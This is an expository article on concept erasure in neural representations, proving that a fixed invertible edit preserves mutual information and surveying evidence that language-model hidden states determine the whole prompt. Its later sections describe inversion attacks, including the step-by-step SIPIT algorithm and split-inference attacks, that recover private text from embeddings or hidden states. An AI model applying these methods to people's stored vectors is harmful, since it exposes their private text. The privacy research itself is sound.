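# Can an Invertible Transformation of a Model's Representations Remove Information?

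## Representations, information and invertible maps

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for an input at some layer. Concept erasure means editing these vectors so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes, while keeping the rest of their content. Some edits have an inverse, a second calculation that turns every edited vector back into the original. Asking precisely whether such an edit can remove information requires some terms from information theory and the mathematics of functions.

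### Representations, probes and edits

The language model BERT computes a vector for each word in a sentence. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "love" has different representations in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Other models, called embedders, compute a single vector for a whole text. For instance, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small outputs 1,536 numbers whatever the length of the text, and a person can't interpret them by looking at them.

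Researchers therefore use probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a concept from a representation. They run the unchanged network on texts with known concept labels, train the classifier on the resulting vectors and measure its accuracy. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe may be a small neural network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that researchers have taken low accuracy to mean either that the property is absent from the representation or that it is present in an unusable form. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

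An edit is a function f that maps the original representation X to a new one, Z = f(X). *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which change the vectors but not the network's parameters, from methods that retrain the network. Post-hoc edits are simpler to reason about. In the formal set-up of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), the edit has access only to X, not to the concept label A, so that it also works on new inputs whose label nobody has recorded.

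### Why people want to remove a concept

The oldest motive for removing information from representations is fairness. Chowdhury and colleagues trace the task to attempts to remove gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors. They give the example of an organisation that builds a résumé-screening system on a large model's representations without having chosen what those representations encode. If they encode gender, the screening system may rely on it. Editing the representations first is a way to prevent this without retraining the large model.

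Privacy is a second motive. Many companies store embeddings instead of the original texts, assuming that a vector keeps the gist but loses the wording. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this assumption with an inversion attack, which reconstructs an input from its representation. One model guesses the text, then a second model compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and corrects the guess, up to five times. The attack exactly recovered 47.4% of 800 short health-related instructions embedded with text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. The rates for two other embedders were 31.6% and 14.8%. The instructions were only 60 to 80 characters long and often formulaic ("What are the symptoms of..."), so the 47.4% rate does not carry over to clinical notes. But it is still far too high for anyone who tried to comply with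 a privacy rule by deleting the texts and keeping only the vectors.

The third motive comes from research on how networks work. A successful probe shows that information is available in a representation. It does not show that the network uses it, a gap that Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, set out to close by experiment: remove the property from the representation, let the network carry on from the edited vector, and see whether its behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the procedure into four checks, with syntax and next-word prediction as the example:

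1. Does the model contain syntactic information at all?
2. Does its next-word prediction get worse after the removal?
3. Is the drop larger than the drop after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does adding the syntactic information back bring performance close to its old level?

Concept erasure has since become a standard method in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, covers it together with probing and again among the applications to AI safety.

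The experiment works only if the edit actually removes the information. Belrose and colleagues (2023) write in *LEACE* that the idea of a model "using" a concept is often vague, but that it at least requires the model's outputs, and therefore its inputs and hidden states, to carry information about the concept. If the edit removes all of that information from the hidden state, the later layers cannot use it. If the edit only puts the information into a form that the experimenter's probe misses, the later layers may still use it, and an unchanged output doesn't show whether the concept mattered.

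### Entropy and mutual information

We can define how much information a representation carries by treating it as a random variable. For a text drawn at random, let X be the vector the network computes and A the text's concept value. The coordinates of X are real numbers, but X has only countably many possible values because there are only countably many sentences, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The definitions can therefore use sums rather than integrals.

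The entropy of X measures how uncertain an observer is about X before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer has learned something else. H(A|X) is the entropy of A computed separately for each value of X, with the probabilities that A has once X is known, and then averaged over the values of X. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

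I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X).

The mutual information between X and A is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about A. It is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X|A). It is zero exactly when X and A are independent, meaning that knowing the vector doesn't change the probability of any concept value. The definition refers only to probabilities, so it describes an observer who knows the whole joint distribution of X and A and can do any calculation.

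A small example will serve from here on. Let X take four values, the vectors x1, x2, x3 and x4, each with probability 1/4. The concept A is 0 for x1 and x2 and 1 for x3 and x4. One can picture four biographies, of a male nurse, a male surgeon, a female nurse and a female surgeon, with gender as the concept to be removed. The entropy of X is

H(X) = −4 × (1/4) × log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

The concept, gender, takes two equally likely values, so H(A) = 1 bit. The vector determines the concept, so H(A|X) = 0 and I(X;A) = 1 bit. Knowing only the concept leaves two equally likely vectors, so H(X|A) = 1 bit. This remaining bit is the profession, which is unrelated to gender and which a good erasure method would ideally keep.

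Mutual information can be a fractional number of bits. Suppose an observer learns only whether the vector is x1 or one of the other three. In a quarter of cases it is x1, and A is 0. In the other three quarters, A is 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves an entropy of about 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.689 bits, so the observer gains roughly 0.311 bits about the concept.

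With a real network nobody knows the probabilities, and this is where probes come back in. Let a probe output a probability q(a|x) for each concept value. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(A|X), the usual training loss expressed in bits. Pimentel and colleagues use the fact that the cross-entropy equals H(A|X) plus a term for the probe's error, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. That term is never negative. It follows that

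I(X;A) ≥ H(A) − (cross-entropy of the probe).

In their experiment on English parts of speech, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. In the four-vector example, a probe that always answers "fifty-fifty" has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the bound is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the mutual information is 1 bit. Information can therefore be present even when a probe performs badly, though a good result does prove its presence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, contrary to the common preference for simple ones.

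### Maps that one can undo

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. It is surjective if every element of its codomain, the set it maps into, is the output of some input. A function with both properties is bijective, and pairs each element of one set with exactly one element of the other. Doubling is a bijection from the whole numbers to the even numbers. As a function from the whole numbers to the whole numbers, it is injective but not surjective, since no whole number doubles to 3.

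A function does not have to be surjective for its inputs to be recoverable from its outputs. The doubling function on the integers never produces 3, but halving any output it does produce gives back the input. Any injective function is a bijection onto its image, the set of outputs it actually produces. Here, "invertible map" means a map that never sends two possible inputs to the same output, so that each input can be recovered from its output. A map that is not invertible merges inputs, which means it sends two or more different inputs to one output, and that output alone does not determine which of them produced it.

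The word "possible" in that definition matters because a function can be invertible on one set of inputs and not on another. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, measure the information that a function loses as H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the output Y is known. They stress that the loss depends on the input's distribution as well as on the function. In their simplest case, squaring a random number from a bell curve centred on zero loses exactly one bit, the sign. If the input can only be positive, squaring loses nothing, because the square root recovers the input. They also study the function x³ − 100x, which sends −10, 0 and 10 all to 0. This function is invertible if the inputs are confined to values more than about 11.5 away from zero, because each output then comes from a single input.

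The same holds for vectors. Suppose the four vectors in the example are the points (1, 1), (2, −1), (3, 2) and (4, 0) in the plane, and an edit deletes the second coordinate. This edit has no inverse on the whole plane, because it maps all points with the same first coordinate to the same output. But it maps the four points that can occur to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a lookup table with four rows can undo it. An edit can therefore have a matrix with no inverse, or reduce the number of dimensions, without losing any information about the inputs that actually occur.

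### Removing and hiding

Chowdhury and colleagues define perfect concept erasure as I(Z;A) = 0. Saillenfest (2026) observes in *MUtE* that a constant function, which maps every representation to the same vector, satisfies this condition but also destroys all other information. A usable definition must therefore also require the edited vectors to keep as much information unrelated to the concept as possible. In the four-vector example, the ideal result is I(Z;A) = 0 with the one bit about the profession intact.

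Two different things can happen when a probe stops working after an edit.

*Removal* lowers the mutual information between representation and concept, so that I(Z;A) < I(X;A), and perfect removal brings it to zero.

*Hiding* lowers what some observers can extract about the concept while the mutual information stays the same, so that I(Z;A) = I(X;A).

The four vectors show how an edit can hide information without removing it. Suppose the edit swaps x2 and x3 and leaves x1 and x4 in place. A probe fitted before the edit answers 0 for x1 and x2 and 1 for x3 and x4, so after the edit it is right for only two of the four inputs. That is chance accuracy, so gender appears to have been removed. But a new probe fitted to the edited vectors can learn that x1 and x3 now go with A = 0 and x2 and x4 with A = 1, and it is right every time. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the swap.

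The doubt this swap illustrates also applies to serious methods. Akbari and colleagues report that a suitable nonlinear classifier can still partly recover attributes that earlier methods were meant to erase. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, say that with existing nonlinear methods it remains uncertain whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object to the kind of function involved. They argue that erasure is by its nature non-invertible, yet two well-known methods train invertible functions to do it, and these come close to being non-invertible only at the end of training. This objection is stronger because it would apply even if every probe anyone tried on the edited vectors had failed.

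Whether the claim is right depends on whether an invertible edit can lower I(X;A) or can only hide the concept from observers who lack the time, skill or key to undo the edit. A short theorem answers this for a single fixed map and an observer with none of these limits.

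## Why a fixed invertible map keeps all the information

If one fixed invertible map f turns every representation X into Z = f(X), then the edited vectors carry exactly as much information about the concept A as the originals did, or I(Z;A) = I(X;A). This follows from applying the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, once to f and once to its inverse.

### The data-processing inequality

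Suppose an edit computes Z from X alone, without consulting the concept A. Someone who already knows X then learns nothing further about A from seeing Z. Three variables with this property form a Markov chain, written A → X → Z, and every such chain satisfies

I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A).

Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, state that information about the starting point cannot increase further along the chain. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the intuition that a person who has X can always apply the edit and then do whatever a person with Z would have done, so Z allows nothing that X doesn't.

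The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of course notes, counts the information that X and Z together carry about A in two ways. It uses conditional mutual information: I(Z;A|X) is the number of bits that Z adds about A for someone who already has X. Starting with X gives

I(X,Z;A) = I(X;A) + I(Z;A|X),

and starting with Z gives

I(X,Z;A) = I(Z;A) + I(X;A|Z).

The term I(Z;A|X) is zero because of the Markov chain. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves

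I(X;A) − I(Z;A) = I(X;A|Z).

The inequality follows because conditional mutual information is never negative. The equation also gives the exact size of the loss, which is the information X adds about the concept when Z is already known. In the example of the four biographies, suppose an edit sends both nurses to one output and both surgeons to another. Someone who sees the output "nurse" would still learn the gender, one full bit, from the original vector, so the edit has removed one bit.

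### The theorem

If f is invertible on the inputs that can occur, it has an inverse g such that g(f(x)) = x for every such input x.

1. Z is a function of X, so A → X → Z is a Markov chain and I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A).
2. X is a function of Z, namely X = g(Z), so A → Z → X is a Markov chain too, and I(X;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

Both inequalities can hold only if I(Z;A) = I(X;A).

This argument holds for any invertible function f, whether it is a rotation, a lookup table or a neural network with a billion parameters. Neither f nor g has to be smooth or easy to compute. When the number of possible vectors is finite, the joint probabilities of X and A fit in a table with one row for each vector and one column for each concept value. An invertible edit renames the rows but leaves every number in place. Mutual information depends only on those numbers, so it stays the same.

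A second route to the theorem shows what it means for erasure. It starts from I(Z;X), the information that the edited vector keeps about the original. A bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* implies that

I(Z;A) ≥ I(Z;X) − H(X|A).

An edit can keep up to H(X|A) bits without revealing the concept, but any further bits it keeps are about the concept. An invertible edit keeps everything, so I(Z;X) = H(X), and it must keep at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits about the concept. In the example, X holds 2 bits and H(X|A) is 1 bit, so an edit that keeps both bits must keep the one about gender. An invertible edit can therefore erase the concept perfectly only if X carried no information about it.

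### Prediction errors stay the same too

Someone worried about a résumé-screening system may care less about bits than about how often a classifier can guess an applicant's gender. The theorem has a counterpart for this. Let ℓ be a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each guess given the true answer. The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any predictor ψ can reach or approach:

R(A|X) = inf E[ℓ(A, ψ(X))],

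where the infimum runs over all predictors. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove a data-processing inequality for this quantity: in a chain A → X → Z, the Bayes risk of predicting A from Z is at least as large as that of predicting it from X, whatever the loss function. Using their inequality in both directions, as before, shows that an invertible edit leaves the Bayes risk unchanged.

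If an edit is invertible and ψ predicts the concept from the original vector, then ψ(g(Z)) predicts it from the edited vector Z by undoing the edit with g and then applying ψ. This gives the same answer as before on every input, so the two predictors have the same accuracy, the same squared error, and the same error rate within any subgroup of people. Because a predictor with the original accuracy still exists, a low probe score after an invertible edit is always due to the probe or its training.

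*On Experiments* and *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) both derive data-processing theorems from the fact that every decision rule available to someone who has Z is also available to someone who has X. Their proof uses neither expected losses nor probability distributions. When the edit is invertible, the reverse is also true, so both people have exactly the same decision rules available. Any measure of success that depends only on the best available rule is therefore the same for both.

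*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) uses this invariance to calculate the lowest possible classification error on complicated data. The data come from a normalizing flow, an invertible network that transforms random vectors drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution. The paper proves that the lowest possible error is the same before and after the transformation, so the value calculated for the simple vectors, where formulas are available, also holds exactly for the complicated data.

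Functions that map different inputs to the same output can lose information. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) notes that transforming the features can raise the lowest possible error but never lower it, and gives the absolute value |x| as an example. If one class lies among the negative numbers and the other is its mirror image among the positive ones, taking absolute values gives both classes the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them.

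### Continuous vectors and the doubling puzzle

Many papers model representations as continuous variables with a probability density p(x). The theorem still holds, but it can look false because an invertible map can change the entropy of a continuous variable.

Stretching a space thins out the density. If an invertible, smooth map f sends x to z, the new density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

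where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x. The density of the vectors with a given concept value a changes by the same factor:

p_Z(z|a) = p_X(x|a) / |det J(x)|.

Mutual information is the average of log₂ [p(z|a) / p(z)]. Changing variables from x to z multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio at z equals the ratio at x. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives a more general form of this calculation, in which both variables undergo a smooth invertible change of coordinates.

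The confusion comes from differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Differential entropy, unlike mutual information, can change under an invertible map: h(Z) = h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|], where J is the map's Jacobian. Doubling a single number adds exactly 1 bit, and doubling every coordinate of a 1,536-number embedding adds 1,536 bits. Doubling or halving the numbers neither creates nor destroys information, so these changes in differential entropy don't measure information gained or lost.

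For example, let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the concept A be 0 when X is below one half and 1 otherwise.

| | h(X) | h(X\|A) | I(X;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X | 0 bits | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| Doubled, 2X | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Halved, X/2 | −1 bit | −2 bits | 1 bit |

Doubling a one-dimensional representation raises both its differential entropy and its conditional differential entropy by one bit, and halving it lowers both by one bit. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it stays the same. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) explains that differential entropy measures randomness relative to a coordinate system, which is also why it can be negative. The useful quantities in communication theory are differences between two such entropies, and a change of coordinates shifts both by the same amount. A drop in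 a representation's differential entropy is therefore not evidence that an edit removed information.

Later work in machine learning assumes this invariance. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, study a training objective that rewards a representation for information about a label and penalizes it for information about the input. They prove that applying an invertible map to the inputs (a continuous one, if the inputs are continuous) doesn't affect whether this objective can lead to any learning. They then require every learnability condition they derive to have the same invariance.

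### Which common edits are invertible

Most of the simple edits researchers make to representations are easy to classify as invertible or not. The table treats each edit as a map on the whole vector space.

| Edit | What it does | Its inverse, or the inputs it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector | Adds the same vector v to every input | Subtract v |
| Rotating | Turns all vectors about the origin | Rotate back |
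| Rescaling | Multiplies each coordinate by a fixed non-zero number | Divide by the same numbers |
| Full-rank whitening | Subtracts the mean, rotates and rescales so that the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 | Reverse the steps |
| Projecting | Deletes the component along a direction u | Merges inputs that differ only along u |
| Zeroing | Sets a coordinate to 0 | Merges inputs that differ only in that coordinate |
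| Clamping | Replaces values outside a range by the nearest limit | Merges all values beyond the same limit |
| Rounding | Replaces a value by the nearest step on a grid | Merges all values that round to the same step |

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a representation to push a model's output towards or away from some behaviour. Adding it can change the output a great deal, because the later layers still use their original weights. But it removes no information, and a new probe can learn to account for the shift.

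Kraskov and colleagues describe whitening as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary, together with a rescaling. Whitening is invertible when it is full-rank, meaning that the data vary in every direction and the method keeps all of them. Some implementations discard the directions with the least variance, which adds a projection. Discarding a direction with exactly zero variance loses no information, since all the inputs have the same value there.

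Chaining invertible edits gives another invertible edit, so a pipeline that shifts, whitens and rotates its vectors still removes no information. With square matrices, a single projection that deletes a direction makes the whole chain non-invertible on the full space. This is because the projection has determinant zero, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. Established linear erasure methods have this form, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* writes them as products of projection matrices applied to x.

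### Turning a direction down

Projection also has a weaker version that is easy to mistake for it. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction associated with a concept, and apply the matrix

M = I − αuuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number that sets the strength of the edit. Any vector x splits into a part along u and a part w at right angles to it, so x = (uᵀx)u + w. Since uᵀw = 0, the edit gives

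Mx = (1 − α)(uᵀx)u + w.

It multiplies the component along u by 1 − α and leaves the rest alone. The determinant is therefore 1 − α. For every α other than 1 the inverse is

M⁻¹ = I + (α/(1 − α)) uuᵀ,

which divides the component along u by 1 − α again. At α = 0.9, for instance, the edit keeps a tenth of the component and the inverse multiplies it by ten. Only α = 1 deletes it. At α = 2 the edit reverses the component's sign, which makes it a mirror reflection, and applying it a second time restores the original vector.

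Of the four points used earlier, (1, 1) and (2, −1) have A = 0, and (3, 2) and (4, 0) have A = 1. A probe that outputs 1 whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.5 therefore classifies all four correctly. Let u be the direction of the first coordinate.

| α | First coordinates after the edit | Old probe | New probe on the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 50% | 100%, with the threshold at 0.25 |
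| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 50% | 100%, with the threshold at −2.5 and the answers reversed |

The old probe cannot distinguish the last three settings, although two of them leave the concept fully readable. Mutual information stays at its original value as α approaches 1, including at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and can fall only at α = 1.

The mutual information may not fall even then. The four points all have different second coordinates, so it is still 1 bit, as it was when the earlier edit deleted the second coordinate instead. Deleting a direction lowers the information about a concept only if it merges inputs that carry different information about that concept.

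### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is beyond dispute, so anyone who wants to hide or remove a concept with invertible maps has to work outside its assumptions. One way is to change how the edit works, which can lower the mutual information itself. Another is to consider an observer with limited computing power or data. The mutual information then stays the same, but it no longer measures what that observer can find out.

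1. One map serves every input, regardless of its class. Suppose an edit consults the label, leaves the two male biographies alone and moves each female biography onto the male one with the same profession. It is invertible within each class, yet the result reveals nothing about gender. Consulting the label can also have the opposite effect. If X says little about A, adding a large vector only when A = 1 writes the concept into the representation.

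2. The map is fixed, and nobody draws it at random and withholds the choice. MIT OpenCourseWare has an example with two independent fair coin flips. Let the first be the concept and the second a key, and publish the concept unchanged if the key is 0 and flipped if it is 1. Both maps are invertible, but the published bit carries no information about the concept for someone without the key. Someone with the key recovers the full bit.

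3. The observer has unlimited computation and data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes an observer who has to predict a concept from a count but doesn't know the average count, on which the prediction depends. Subtracting the true average from every count is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged, yet this observer now predicts better. Adding the average back makes the prediction worse again. Limited model capacity matters as well. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues found that networks with 128 neurons per layer needed a stronger reward for label information before they learned anything than networks with 512 did, on the same data.

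4. Arithmetic is exact. At α = 0.99 the four first coordinates become 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and a computer that kept only one decimal place would store all of them as 0. Real number formats keep more digits, but they also round, and noise added after the edit can drown a small component in the same way.

5. The observer sees the whole edited vector and nothing else. If only some coordinates are visible, an invertible edit can move the concept out of view by swapping a coordinate that carries it with a hidden one that does not. Extra knowledge matters too. An observer who also has the original text may know more about the concept than I(X;A), so a fair comparison must give the observer the same extra knowledge before and after the edit.

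## How much of the input a network's hidden states keep

An invertible edit preserves whatever information a representation holds, so its effect depends on how much of the input the network has kept up to that point. A theorem and several experiments now indicate that the hidden states of ordinary language models, meaning the vectors they compute at their intermediate and final layers, almost always determine the entire prompt. Many researchers had expected hidden states to keep much less, because networks contain many operations that can map different inputs to the same output.

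### An image classifier that discards nothing

A network that sorts photographs into categories has to give very different pictures of dogs the same label. A common explanation of how it does this was that it gradually discards details that don't affect the category. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) tested this with a classifier in which every layer up to the last few steps has an exact inverse.

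Each block of their network splits its input into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = y and y′ = x + F(y),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and nonlinear functions. Some blocks also rearrange the numbers. To undo the block, one reads y off from x′, computes F(y) again and subtracts it from y′. F itself doesn't need an inverse. If F squares its input, for instance, the pair (3, 2) becomes (2, 7), and 7 − 2² gives back the 3, even though squaring merges 2 and −2.

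They trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The larger one got 24.7% of the test images wrong, the same as ResNet, a standard network of the time, but it needed 181 million parameters to ResNet's 26 million. The smaller one, with 29 million parameters, got 26.7% wrong. Invertibility therefore made the network less accurate for its size, but a network doesn't have to discard information to classify well. Running the smaller version backwards from its last invertible layer reproduced the test images with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Only the steps after that layer, which average over image positions and project onto the categories, lose information.

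Simple classifiers were more accurate when trained on deeper layers, although all the layers carried the same information about the category. Accuracy rose because the deeper layers arranged that information in a way the classifiers could use more easily.

### Why different prompts get different states

i-RevNet is invertible because its designers made it so. Nobody designs language models that way. Most of them are decoder-only transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for every token at every layer. Each vector depends on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole prompt.

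Some components of a transformer merge different vectors. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one and then rescales the result, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same. But the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many prompts. Two prompts end up with the same state only if some component merges their particular vectors. Similarly, deleting a coordinate in the earlier example merged infinitely many points of the plane but kept the four vectors distinct.

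*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such coincidences have probability zero. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final vector when a model with parameters θ reads the prompt s. Suppose the parameters start at random values drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and then go through any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, r(s; θ) differs from r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′.

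The proof for an untrained model has five steps.

1. Fix two prompts and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². This function of the parameters is zero exactly when the two prompts collide.
2. The function h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This is true of each operation in the transformer, provided its activation function is smooth enough, and it remains true when one combines them.
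3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
4. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the final vector contains only that token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position.
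5. The parameter settings that make this pair collide therefore have no volume. There are finitely many pairs, so all the bad settings together have no volume either, and a random draw misses them with probability one.

Training doesn't move the parameters into the bad set either. A gradient step maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step, and they still miss the bad set. The result depends on the step size. With a single parameter and the loss θ²/2, a step of size 1 would send every starting value to 0, while a step of size 0.5 only halves it. The argument also covers training on small batches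 of data, however they are chosen.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the parameters are, or almost all parameter settings keep all prompts apart.

The exceptions are easy to construct by hand. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing in the network. Von Strauss notes that the proof also doesn't cover some common practices, including clipping gradients, updating parameters in low precision, and using ReLU, a popular activation function with a kink at zero. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem describes an idealized version of how companies train their models. It also guarantees only that two states differ, even if by just 10⁻³⁰, so researchers had to measure whether real models keep prompts usefully far apart.

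### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair. That is about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two states as colliding if their distance was below 10⁻⁶, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pairs were this far apart:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
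|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest of these distances is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow from left to right, but the vectors also get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the vectors, they stayed roughly level across layers, so the growth doesn't show that deeper layers separate prompts better. He compared another 100,000 texts in Llama and Qwen models and again found no two identical states, although coarse rounding made some of them identical.

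Random prompts are mostly very different from one another, so they are a weak test. For a harder one, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They counted more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions. But any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts.

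### SIPIT: recovering a prompt token by token

If every prompt has its own state, one could in principle identify the prompt by trying every possibility, but a 20-token GPT-2 prompt has about 10⁹⁴ candidates. The algorithm SIPIT, also by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the states at all positions. It requires the model's weights and every token's vector at some layer. An attacker might get these from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model between several computers.

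1. The first vector depends only on the first token. SIPIT picks a candidate token, runs the model on it and compares the result with the observed vector.
2. If they don't match, it tries another candidate. Gradients indicate which tokens are worth trying first.
3. Once a candidate matches within a small tolerance, SIPIT keeps it as the first token.
4. The second vector depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known. SIPIT appends candidates to it until one reproduces the second vector, and continues like this to the end of the prompt.

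In the worst case, SIPIT needs 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, for 20 tokens. It can confirm each token separately, so the trial counts for the positions add up instead of multiplying.

In the main experiment, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's hidden states without error. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, which shows that the algorithm doesn't depend on guessing plausible English. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Trying the tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 65 minutes per prompt. An older method that uses gradients to search for prompts recovered none of them. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens each without error. It took about nine minutes per prompt and tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary per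 token.

### Other ways to read hidden states

SIPIT chooses a real token at every step of its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) instead lets the candidate be any vector. For each position, it adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model's output is close to the observed state, then finds the nearest real tokens and tests them. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, this recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. SIPIT was more accurate and faster on the same data, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with about 31 for the second setting.

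Two of their observations matter more than the speed. Most of the errors are in words such as "the", "and" and "of", which matter least to an attacker and whose embeddings lie in a crowded region, while names, digits and technical terms are recovered almost perfectly. The attacker can also check the recovery without seeing the original text. Running the model on a correctly recovered prompt reproduces the observed states almost exactly, whereas a single wrong token leaves an error about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

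In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. Supporters present this as a privacy measure because the text never leaves the device. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the role of a server that knows all the weights. Their attack adjusts the embeddings of all the tokens at once until they reproduce the states the server received, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. With the first five layers on the user's device, it recovered more than 99% of the tokens for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. On shortened prompts it took 0.78 minutes, compared with 4.92 for SIPIT, which reruns the model on longer and longer prefixes.

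Recovery became harder when Fan and colleagues moved more layers to the device. In a test on the smallest Qwen3 model, in which the device also set half of the numbers in each state to zero, the share of correct tokens in the reconstruction fell from 99.8% with two layers to 77.7% with seven. They suggest that each layer loses some information and also makes the search more difficult. But by the injectivity theorem they cite, the states before the zeroing lose no information about the input, so only the more difficult search can make recovery from those states harder. Depth also does not stop every attack. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports inversion of internal states in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

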